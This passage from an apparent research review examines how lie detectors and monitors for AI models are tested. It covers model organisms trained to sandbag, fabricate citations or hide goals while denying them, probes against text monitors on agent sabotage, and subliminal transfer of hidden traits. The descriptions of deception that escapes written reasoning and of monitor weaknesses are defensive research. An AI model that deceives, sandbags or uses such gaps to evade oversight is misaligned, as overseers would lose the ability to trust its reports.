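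Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Some creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One team wrote that its underperforming models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). Many of the organisms were built on Llama-3.3-70B, whose reports about itself were unreliable, so asking such a model whether it lied is a poor way to get a label. When asked about four hidden behaviors it didn't have, Llama without any special training confessed to them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

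They therefore trained their own organisms on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models that write out their reasoning. They chose seven hidden behaviors, such as fabricating citations on AI safety questions, making deliberate mistakes on math questions in English, and assuming that every user is a woman. One combination of model and behavior didn't produce consistent lying, which left 13 organisms.

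To make each model organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behavior and told the model to acknowledge it in its reasoning but deny it in its answers. They collected the model's responses under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the results without the prompt. One organism assumed the user was female, and when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the user was female but replied that it had no information.

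Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They had trained the organisms on written reasoning, so the reasoning might have been recited from training. They therefore also tested the beliefs on new kinds of questions where the belief was relevant but not asked about. The gender organisms acted on the assumed gender in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for the male-gender organism from Liars' Bench. The math organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new math questions.

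The detectors then had to separate false denials of the hidden behavior from honest denials of behaviors the organism didn't have. For example, a model that secretly assumed the user's gender could honestly deny knowing the user's age. The table gives medians and includes prompted lies by the same two Qwen models for comparison.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
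|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, well above the other three.

The Apollo probe still tended to score lies above honest denials, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the threshold set on ordinary chatbot answers no longer fit. A better threshold would have recovered some of the lost accuracy, though an AUROC of 0.75 is too low to rely on.

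Training explains only part of the drop. Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender instructions as a system prompt to a Qwen model with no special training. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still scored near chance, so they seem to detect this kind of lie poorly whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The DYL probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline.

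Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors can add useful evidence to an audit, which requires only a moderate signal. The strong hope is that they can support confident claims about belief, for instance that a model has at most a 5% chance of believing it has some harmful goal. The researchers consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods.

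### The circularity in verifying beliefs

Researchers can't use a lie as a test case until they have shown that the model believes the opposite. Showing this is itself a kind of lie detection, so a test can contain only lies that some method has already detected. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity.

In their study, they identified lies by reading the chain of thought, which kept the lies that a reader of the reasoning could identify. The chain-of-thought judge also reads the reasoning, and they acknowledge that its score of 0.82 is partly a result of this selection. The judge would probably do worse on lies that the organisms didn't write about, but the study has no such lies to measure the difference.

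The effect on the probes is harder to predict. A belief that a model writes down may also be easier to find in its activations, in which case the selection helped the probes too and their real performance is lower still. But lies that never reach the written reasoning may also be quite visible in the activations. Cooney and colleagues say researchers need to find out how being detectable by one method relates to being detectable by others.

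The low probe scores are therefore strong evidence that these probes failed on these organisms, but only weak evidence about how probes compare with readers on lies in general. The study also used two closely related Qwen models and a training method that imitates a system prompt. A model that learned to lie another way might represent its lies differently.

### Probes trained on a broader set of falsehoods

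In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* reported much better results for probes, including on seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues released. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI trained the probes on a new dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), which contains 163,016 conversations.

The researchers distinguish between contextual and introspective falsehoods. A falsehood is contextual if the conversation contains evidence against it, as when a software tool reports a failed test and the model tells the user that the test passed. It is introspective if the label depends on knowledge about the model, such as whether it has a hidden goal. FIBS contains only contextual falsehoods, including some that contradict well-known facts, so a reader can label every conversation without knowing which model produced it. In most conversations, the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer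 accurately?" and a truthful or untruthful reply. A check with an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, suggested that about 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

This approach offers a way around the problem, raised in the previous section, that supervised probes need labeled examples of a concept. The researchers trained probes on lies that can be identified from the text, then tested whether the probes also detected lies that can't. They used larger probes than Cooney and colleagues. The researchers' axial probe, a small neural network, combines activations from six layers and every token of the last exchange.

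The first tests involved sabotage by models using software tools. For example, a model might have to pay back a user's friends while following a secret instruction to send $5,000 to a stranger. Claude Haiku 5.5, which was told about the secret task, marked the step where the model began to pursue it, and all later steps counted as sabotage. The text monitors received the model's messages and actions but not its reasoning or secret instructions.

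| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 14 scenarios | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 628 system administration tasks | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These differences are small, but the probes had a larger advantage at low false alarm rates. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The strongest commercial models may not have had a fair test as monitors, because their providers blocked many of the requests.

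The labels in these tests come from an annotator with more knowledge than the monitors, so they don't simply reproduce a monitor's judgment. But much of the sabotage is visible in the actions. A payment to a stranger, for example, looks suspicious even without that extra knowledge. That is probably why the text monitors also scored above 0.97.

### Whether the FIBS labels escape the circularity

The claim that probes catch unverbalized deception rests on three other tests, whose labels come from quite different sources.

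In the first, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a note saying that the answer key gave a particular option as correct. If the model switched to that option without mentioning the key in its visible answer, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key and supplied the reply "Yes". They labeled that reply using the model's ten earlier answers, so no annotator read any text for signs of a lie. On all but the smallest models, the axial probe separated true and false replies almost perfectly.

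These labels avoid the circularity of selecting by written reasoning, but they assume that a belief shown in one context carries over to another, which Smith and colleagues question. In one published example, the model's reasoning on a switched answer treats the key as something to accept as true for the exercise. That sounds more like following an instruction than lying, although the model's later claim that it would have answered the same way is still false. A text reader who knows the correct answer might also do fairly well here, because capable models usually believe that answer and the reader could guess when the key had changed the model's response.

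The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each answer and scored how likely it was to contain a falsehood. The researchers kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. All four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

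A text reader assigned all the labels for this test, so any reader with similar knowledge could do the same. The researchers had in mind a company that could only use monitors with the same censorship, and a probe would be valuable there. But Haiku's scores measure whether an answer is false and are not direct evidence that the model believed otherwise. Each model's honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, so a probe could have improved its score by recognizing the topic.

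The third test is the closest to the study by Cooney and colleagues. It used their seven organisms on Qwen 3.6 27B and an eighth that the FAR.AI researchers trained to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, while denying that goal. The researchers counted a denial as a lie only if a judge given the hidden goal labeled it a lie and a chain-of-thought monitor flagged it. The monitor used the same prompt as the judge in Cooney and colleagues' study. The test is therefore still circular, because it excluded any lie that left no trace in the written reasoning.

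The researchers deleted the reasoning before computing the activations, so the probe couldn't rely on text where the model had stated its goal. A reader of the remaining conversation would see only a question and a plausible denial. The test shows that a probe can detect a lie without the written reasoning, in models that write about the lie when they reason.

They also tested a simpler method, asking the organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". The table gives AUROCs for both methods with the reasoning deleted.

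| Hidden behavior | Axial probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Underperforms on math in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 |
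| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two methods had the same median, and the model's own answer was much better for both gender organisms. These organisms deny their goals in words, but the probabilities they assign to "No" and "Yes" still reveal most of the lies. The lies are therefore largely verbalizable in this report's sense, even though they can't be judged from text. This is what one would expect if the researchers had selected models that could put the lie into words. The test is good evidence that access to the model helps, but it gives little reason to prefer activations to questioning the model and reading its output probabilities.

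With false alarms limited to 2%, however, the median share of lies caught was 40% for the probe and 39% for the model's own answer.

On the seven shared organisms, *Telling FIBS* reports a median AUROC of 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the DYL probe. For that comparison, the researchers left the written reasoning in the conversation, so the activations may have included information from it. The two studies also used different training data, control questions and types of probe. The type of probe alone accounted for 0.09 to 0.21 of the gap, depending on which layer of the simpler probe they compared.

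Bird Labs gives the cleanest test of whether a probe responds to the lie or to the subject of the question. The organism pursues its goal only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. For a free customer it behaves like an ordinary model, so the same denial is true. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-alarm rate and flagged 2% of the true ones to free customers. The wording of the denials is not enough to separate the two, but a reader who had studied the organism and knew the customer's type could do it. Even among free customers, denials about Bird Labs tended to score higher than other honest answers (AUROC 0.75), so some of the probe's signal may come from the topic, or from traces of the goal that remain when it is inactive.

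The label and the probe disagree on the math organism. Its reasoning includes statements that it has been trained to underperform, so the chain-of-thought monitor labels its denials as lies, but the probe barely separates them from honest ones. The FAR.AI researchers argue that the organism may not really believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. When they put an example of a deliberate mistake earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. An activation oracle, a separate method for describing activations in words, also had the most difficulty with this organism.

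The researchers' explanation is plausible, especially since the organism had learned its reasoning from a script. But it relies partly on the probe's low score as evidence that the label is wrong. The added example also gave the model new information about its own behavior, so it may have created the belief that the probe then detected. If the researchers are right, some labels taken from written reasoning mark sincere statements as lies; otherwise, the probe missed most of the lies this organism told. Settling this would take evidence of the organism's belief that comes from neither its reasoning nor the probe.

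## Labels that do not come from reading the text

To settle whether the math organism was lying, researchers would need labels that depend on neither a reader nor the detector under test. A few labels already meet that condition, such as the professions that Kantamneni and colleagues took from a sports database. Labels can also come from the tags people put on their own posts, the identity of the model that wrote a text, what a model did next, a rule trained into a model, a comparison between two runs, or a vector added to the activations.

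Readers may still be able to infer some of these labels from the text. A new source of labels may also introduce a confound, a difference between the positive and negative examples other than the concept. A detector can then score well by picking up the confound.

### Tags from authors

Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer forums where people tag their own posts. Someone who asks about a baseball league might tag the post "baseball" and "mlb". *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used these tags to label SAE features. In AxBench, language models wrote the feature descriptions, and steering with those features worked poorly.

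Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and added other users' comments to each post. They ran these texts through Gemma 2 9B and counted a feature as detecting a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it was active passed a threshold. They then compared the posts each feature detected with the posts that had each tag. A feature that mostly detected posts tagged "baseball" received the label "baseball".

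They scored each match with a modified F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

Jørgensen and Hansen score a feature by 2TP/(2TP + c·FP + FN), where TP is the number of tagged posts the feature detects, FP is the number of untagged posts it detects, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. The ordinary F1 score has c = 1, but they chose a setting that makes c about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature detects 60 of them and 5 other posts. Its ordinary F1 score is 120/(120 + 5 + 40) = 0.73, but its score with c = 10 is 120/(120 + 50 + 40) = 0.57.

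They found that this heavy penalty for false alarms worked much better, and they suspect this is because people who write posts leave out tags. Someone who mentions Europe in a post about applying for a PhD may not tag it "Europe", so a feature that responds to every mention of Europe would get false alarms on such posts. Under the penalty, the best threshold is high, so a feature counts as detecting Europe only in posts that discuss it at length. The tag therefore comes closer to meaning "is mainly about Europe" than "mentions Europe".

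Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma with the best matches and scored the answers as in AxBench. On several forums, the features worked about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting still did better. Some of the improvement came from choosing better features, since the selected features beat random ones even when both kept their old descriptions.

Prompting also improved when the concept was a tag. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood these simpler labels better than the descriptions in AxBench. This is expected, because people choose tags to help others find posts by topic. A tag is a short, familiar name, which also makes it a good instruction for a language model.

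With author tags, no language model assigns the labels, but the concepts still come from human vocabulary, so a concept without a name has no tag. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with too few posts, which they note may have favored popular topics. A reader could probably guess most of the remaining tags from the posts, although not always which of several topics the author would tag. A language model still judged the steered answers, and it sometimes gave the lowest concept score to an answer that matched the tag.

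### Which model wrote the text

Researchers who generate texts themselves can label each one with the model that wrote it and the instructions it had. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that such a label can matter even when the text seems to contain no trace of it. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only outputs with no reference to the trait and finetuned a student model on them. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often. They call this transfer of a trait through unrelated data subliminal learning.

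Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that language models acting as judges failed to identify it, as did models given hundreds or thousands of the examples in their prompts. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance.

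Activations do not necessarily reveal a label that readers miss. Hadley and Gultepe ran an unmodified model on a teacher's lists and on ordinary lists, and compared its average activations. The difference had no recognizable connection to the teacher's animal. A probe trained on labeled examples might still have found the label, but they did not train one.

### A better text reader for subliminal data

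The text did contain the information, as Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, showed with a different kind of reader. A base model is a language model before its developers train it to act as an assistant. Amram gave a base model a short description of an assistant that loves owls, then measured how probable the base model found a given list of numbers as that assistant's reply. He did the same with an assistant that loves trains. The score for a list x is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

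Λ(x) = log P(x | owl description) − log P(x | train description)

A positive score favors the owl-loving teacher. This method uses only the text and two descriptions, without labeled examples or the teacher's activations, so it counts as a text reader.

A single list gave an AUROC of only 0.62, but adding the scores of 30 lists raised it to 0.96. This is close to the gain we would expect if the lists' scores were independent. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.62 means the group averages are about 0.43 standard deviations apart. Adding 30 independent scores multiplies the gap between the averages by 30 but the spread only by √30, so the groups end up 0.43 × √30 ≈ 2.4 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95.

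Amram compared the method with two prompted models, the post-trained Olmo 3 model that had written the texts and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both were given the two candidate instructions and had to pick the one that produced each text. The table gives AUROCs for decisions based on 30 texts.

| Texts | Base model's probabilities | Olmo, prompted | GPT-4.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, owls or trains | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
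| Number lists, owls or eagles | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Number lists, owls or no instruction | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Advice, secret wish to harm or no instruction | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

With an AUROC of 0.02, Olmo almost always rated the ordinary lists as more owl-like than the owl-loving teacher's lists. It separated the two groups very well but in the wrong direction, so reversing its scores would give 0.98. Amram did not reverse them because knowing that they were backwards takes labeled examples. With a few labeled examples, prompted Olmo would have outperformed the base model on that row.

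For the advice in the last row, Amram told Olmo that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but that the situation offered no opportunity to do so and it should act helpful, harmless and honest. Olmo then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Neither Amram nor the prompted models could see any sign of a secret intention in the answers. Qwen's base model still reached 0.82 on them, so the model that reads the text doesn't even have to come from the same family as the model that wrote it.

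*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why such a reader can exist. Let s* be the teacher's true instruction and s any candidate. The average penalty −log p(y | x, s) for the teacher's replies y to questions x equals a constant plus a distance between the model's replies under s* and under s. That distance is zero when s is the true instruction and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise. With enough data and access to the teacher's model, one could therefore in principle find the instruction by minimizing the average penalty.

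In practice, the search is hard. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini propose instructions over many rounds, showing it examples of the data and the scores of its earlier proposals. It named the teacher's animal in 0 of 20 attempts, while their own method named it in 18 of 20. They first find the vectors that best explain the data when given to a model in place of the instruction, then ask that model to put the vectors into words. The model could verbalize the information, but only after the researchers had used its weights to bring the information into a form it could describe.

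The trait also changes the student's weights. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had one teacher produce datasets for several tasks and finetuned a separate copy of the student on each. They reasoned that the hidden trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while useful skills should vary with the task. Their estimate divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across copies. Suppose three copies move 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in the direction of the trait and 2, 6 and 10 units in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average, but the division gives about 150 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill. The method recovered animal preferences without any labels for them. However, it always returns some direction, so someone still has to check whether that direction corresponds to a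 trait.

### Confounds in labels based on origin

Researchers who want to show that a trait is invisible in the text usually remove the texts that reveal it. Amram's filter for answers mentioning animals, nature or trains removed 48% of the owl-loving teacher's advice, compared with 2% of the advice from the model without an instruction. A filter like this biases the comparison against text readers because it removes the examples they could judge most easily, whereas text-labeled datasets tend to leave out the examples readers can't judge.

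The filter also left other clues in the data. The remaining owl-loving answers used the word "I" 56% of the time, compared with 4% for ordinary answers. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by style without detecting anything about owls.

A label based on origin also records an instruction, and the model may not have formed the intention it was instructed to have. When Amram gave the model instructed to secretly wish harm a chance to act on that wish, a judge found its answers harmful no more often than those of the model without the instruction. Giving the base model a general description of an assistant with a hidden intention perfectly separated the owl-loving answers from ordinary ones, although the owl instruction had nothing hidden in it. Amram concludes that such a description mostly detects that the model had some instruction.

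Labeling a student by its teacher's trait is riskier still, because the student may not have acquired the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the transfer disappears when researchers finetune all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also largely disappears when the student's system prompt in testing differs from the one in training. In the study by van der Weijden and colleagues, Ministral 8B showed almost no transfer, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants after training on lists from an elephant-loving teacher. Researchers who labeled that Qwen student "loves elephants" would be wrong, even though they knew where its training data came from.

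### What the model does next

Labels can come from outcomes, without anyone judging whether a concept is present in the text the detector sees. Earlier examples included whether a model answered a factual question correctly and whether a person agreed to donate. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, used a model's next answer as the outcome. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models, cut off the written reasoning after each sentence, and made the model answer from that point. An automated judge marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and each detector predicted that mark using only the request and the reasoning up to the cut.

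The reasoning was often a poor predictor of whether the answer would be safe. In one case, a model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not help, then gave harmful instructions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model on three collections of harmful requests, with safe answers counted as positives.

| Detector | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
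| Random guess at the training proportions | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Text classifier trained on the labels | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Automated judge reading the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

In a smaller test, Chan and colleagues put the probe's 100 training examples into GPT-4.1's prompt, and the probe still did better. The probe also outperformed seven graduate students in computer science. The students who studied the labeled examples did worse than those who relied on intuition, apparently because they picked up irrelevant clues such as the length of the reasoning.

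On two other reasoning models, the probe still had the highest F1 scores, but the automated judge did better on a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, slightly on one model and clearly on the other. For this result, the judge read the reasoning one paragraph at a time and flagged it if any paragraph looked unsafe. Part of the probe's advantage in F1 may therefore come from a better threshold.

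These results are among the better evidence that activations can add something to what a monitor gets from reading text, but the label itself is easy to judge from the text of the answer. A text monitor could get the label right by waiting for the answer, so the probe's advantage is that it can predict the label before the answer is written. Chan and colleagues found that activations after 20 sentences of reasoning could predict whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe.

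Chance limits how well any detector can score on such labels, because a model may answer the same text safely on one run and unsafely on the next. Suppose half of the cut-off passages lead to safe answers 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A detector that output these exact probabilities would still reach an AUROC of only 0.90, because some passages get the less likely label. A score below 1 therefore does not prove that the detector missed anything.

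A probe can also learn which kinds of request a model usually refuses, much as probes in an earlier study learned which questions models generally find easy. This might be enough to predict many outcomes without tracking anything about the model's current plan. Comparing models adds another complication. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studies post-training intended to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, and it uses Chan and colleagues' procedure on models before and after that training. For each model, the text monitors and the probe see the same passages and labels, but each model writes its own passages. A monitor could therefore do better on the trained model because that model's answers had become easier to predict.

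### A rule trained into the model

Researchers can also train a model to follow a rule and use the rule to assign the labels. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In a simple invented example, a model gives correct sums, except that its answers for Bob are always ten too high. Anyone who knows the rule can work out both the correct sum and the answer the model will give Bob. Researchers can then test whether a probe finds the correct sum in the activations while the model is writing the wrong one. Chan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that simple linear probes can help reveal untruthful answers.

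A text reader that can do the sum can easily recover these labels, and one that knows the rule doesn't need to do the sum. Mallen and colleagues chose such questions deliberately because they wanted a stand-in for questions that people can't check, and a test needs known answers. Researchers can make the comparison harder by training the probe on easy questions and testing it on hard ones. But if the text reader is a strong model that can answer them all, the test doesn't show what happens when no reader can.

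The trigger is a confound because it always appears with one kind of answer, so a probe trained to separate true answers from false ones might learn only whether Bob is in the prompt. If the model has only learned a habit, as some models trained to lie may have, the rule labels the answer correctly but mislabels what the model knows.

Later model organisms use triggers that look more like ordinary circumstances. The math organism, for example, underperforms only in English. To keep the behavior from spreading, Cooney and colleagues also trained the model on boundary cases where the rule doesn't apply.

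Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that conditional rules can be harder to trace than simple preferences. He first trained students on the outputs of teachers that favored a company's name, but excluded the name itself from the training. The students' average probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40, because the teachers had also shifted probability to related tokens. A scan for tokens with unusually high probability could detect this. He then repeated the experiment with a teacher that tended to agree with users' false claims, excluding words that signal agreement or correction. The student showed about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four audits missed it. The student's behavior depended on the situation, so there was no single token for a scan to find.

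Researchers know the rule in such cases because they trained the model to follow it, but an outside auditor would not. Amram reports that audits using only a model's outputs largely failed to find a narrow secret loyalty that other researchers had trained into it. Rule-based labels therefore work well for testing detectors that have to find an unknown behavior, but they are less useful for showing what the model believes about that behavior.

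### An input the detector does not see

A researcher can run a model on a question twice, once with a hint and once without, and label the response to the hinted question by whether the hint changed the answer. *Telling FIBS* used a version of this method with answer keys. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) calls a response "motivated" if the model gives the answer the hint suggests but would not have given it without the hint. This label depends on both runs, so it can't be read directly from either one.

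In one example from that paper, a hint pointed to option B, and the model switched to B. Its written reasoning argued for B without mentioning the hint. A text monitor based on GPT-5-nano classified the response as not motivated, even though its instructions described the hint and gave the hinted answer. A probe on the model's activations gave a score of 0.954 for motivated reasoning. The monitor did not have the answer the model would have given without the hint. A single example can't show how often the monitor and probe disagree in this way.

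As with the answer keys, a reader can often guess the label when the hinted answer is wrong. When the hinted answer is correct, the model might have chosen it anyway, so the reader would need to know how this particular model tends to answer, or run it on the question without the hint.

Chance can produce false labels here too. Suppose a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a hint toward B has no effect. If the model runs once without the hint and once with it, it will answer A and then B in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases, and the second answer will get the label "motivated". The filter in *Telling FIBS* avoids most of these errors by requiring ten identical answers without the key. The model in this example would give ten A's in a row only 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the time.

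Even when a label is correct, the model may be hiding its use of the hint, or it may have sincerely changed its mind, as a student might after seeing the answers at the back of a book. Keeping only the questions that the model always answers the same way also removes those it is uncertain about, where hints probably have the most influence in practice.

### A vector added to the activations

In concept injection, researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's activations, so they know which concept they put there and when. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic used the method to study introspection by asking the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The model sometimes said it did and named the injected concept, which Amram counts as evidence of limited introspective access.

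If the text is fixed before the injection, it is the same with and without the vector, so a reader who sees only that text can't recover the label. If the model keeps writing after the injection, the concept may show up in its words, which is the effect steering relies on. A fair test of access therefore has to hide anything the model writes afterwards, or show that it contains no clue to the label. Oldfield and colleagues' test met this condition, but it used a random vector, which has no meaning, unlike an injected concept.

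The label is reliable, but detecting it may be too easy. Suppose researchers inject a reading vector w with strength α, then use the same vector as a detector. The new score is

(h + αw) · w = h · w + α(w · w)

The injection raises the score by α(w · w), whatever the text is about. In the bridge example from earlier, w was (2, −1), so w · w = 5. A text with the activation (1, 2) scores 0. Injecting the bridge vector at strength 1 moves the activation to (3, 1), the average for real bridge texts, and raises the score to 5. The detector therefore gives the injected state the same score as the average bridge text. In a real model, with thousands of entries per activation, a text about a bridge would also affect many parts of the activations that the injected vector doesn't change.

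Hadley and Gultepe found evidence that the difference matters. They gave some teachers an animal preference through an instruction and others through an injected vector. To make the vector for owls, they took the model's activation after a request to talk about owls and subtracted the average activation over 55 animals. They added the vector at one middle layer for every token while the teacher wrote lists of numbers.

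Students came to prefer their teacher's animal whether the teacher had an injected vector or an instruction, but their activations changed in different ways. When students trained on lists from injected teachers, their activations changed mainly at the layer where the researchers had injected the vector, and in a direction similar to the vector's. When the researchers translated that change into words for a teacher with a cat vector, they got "cats". Students of teachers with a cat instruction showed no such change, even though they preferred cats about as strongly or more strongly.

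Hadley and Gultepe also tried training only a single added vector on the lists. This transferred the preference from injected teachers but not from instructed ones. They explain that an instruction affects activations at every layer and changes what the model attends to, whereas the injected vector is added in one place. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from students of two small models, but it suggests that the same preference can correspond to different internal states depending on how it was induced.

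A detector that finds injected concepts may fail on concepts that arise from the text or from training. A large injected vector can push activations outside their usual range, so the detector might be responding to the unusual activations rather than to the concept. Comparing its response to the concept vector with its response to a random vector of the same size would help to distinguish these cases. A stronger check would be to train a detector on injected concepts and test it on the same concepts in natural text, though someone would again have to label that text.

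### How the labeling schemes compare

| Source of the label | What fixes the label | Could a text reader recover it? | New confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author tags | The words an author chose for a post | Mostly, since tags name the main topics | Authors omit minor topics, and rare tags drop out |
| Origin of the text | The instruction the writing model had | Often not by prompting, but sometimes from a base model's probabilities | Differences in style, and filters that remove what readers would notice |
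| Outcomes | What the model does later | Fully after the outcome, and partly before it | Chance, and learning which requests a model usually refuses |
| Trained rule | A rule the researchers chose | Yes, if the reader knows the rule or can check the answer | The trigger itself, and habits without a matching belief |
| Changed input | Whether a hint changed the answer | Partly, by knowing what the model would normally answer | Random changes of answer, and sincere changes of mind |
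| Added vector | The concept the researchers injected | No, if the text was fixed beforehand | An artificial state that may be easier to detect than a natural one |

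## Concepts found in a model before they are named

Each labeling scheme in the previous section starts with a concept that somebody has already chosen, such as a forum tag, a love of owls or a rule about Bob. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers work out what the features correspond to only after the SAE has learned them. This has led researchers to concepts they hadn't thought of testing. It is much less clear that SAEs can lead them to concepts nobody can describe, because researchers usually discard those concepts when they name the features.

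### Concepts given in advance and concepts to be found

SAEs did no better than simpler methods in the comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs do poorly when the researcher supplies the concept, and much better when the task is to find out which concepts matter. They sort the evidence as follows:

| Task | Example | Concept | Result for SAEs |
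|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is this the name of a basketball player? | Given | No better than simpler methods |
| Steering | Make the answers mention the Golden Gate Bridge | Given | Worse than prompting and finetuning |
| Unlearning | Remove knowledge related to biosecurity | Given | Negative |
| Hypothesis generation | Which concepts predict clicks on a headline? | To be found | More significant findings than rival methods |
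| Explaining a model's output | What does a model represent after the first line of a poem? | To be found | A feature for the planned rhyme |

The last row comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), where a model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, and interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the poem.

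Peng and colleagues explain why an unreliable feature can still be useful for discovery. A feature that misses half the headlines that mention surprise is a bad detector of surprise, but it may still lead a researcher to suspect that surprise attracts clicks. She can then label all the headlines for surprise and check. Errors in the feature do less harm because this check doesn't use the feature.

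The distinction fits the results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known, and they don't report testing the same SAE on both kinds of task. The same five researchers wrote the hypothesis generation study, one of their two main positive examples. They acknowledge that SAEs have recently done better on some tasks with a given concept, including steering with more carefully chosen features.

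### What "unknown" means

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it will answer the question. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks. Peng and colleagues also treat concepts as natural-language descriptions, so any concept that is unknown in their sense can be described in words once someone finds it.

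A concept found before it is named is different from one that cannot be put into words. The table separates whether the researcher knows a concept in advance from whether a short description can convey it.

| | A short description conveys it | Only examples convey it |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher chooses it in advance | "Mentions a bridge" | "Written by Ana" |
| The researcher has to find it | Surprise, as a predictor of clicks | A pattern in a chess program's play that players have no word for |

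Peng and colleagues describe surprising discoveries, which show that SAEs can reduce the bias from testing only the concepts that researchers think to list. These discoveries do not show whether SAEs can also help with concepts that have no description.

### Finding what makes readers click

The news site Upworthy randomly showed its readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) used these headlines to test HypotheSAEs, a method for finding concepts that predict an outcome.

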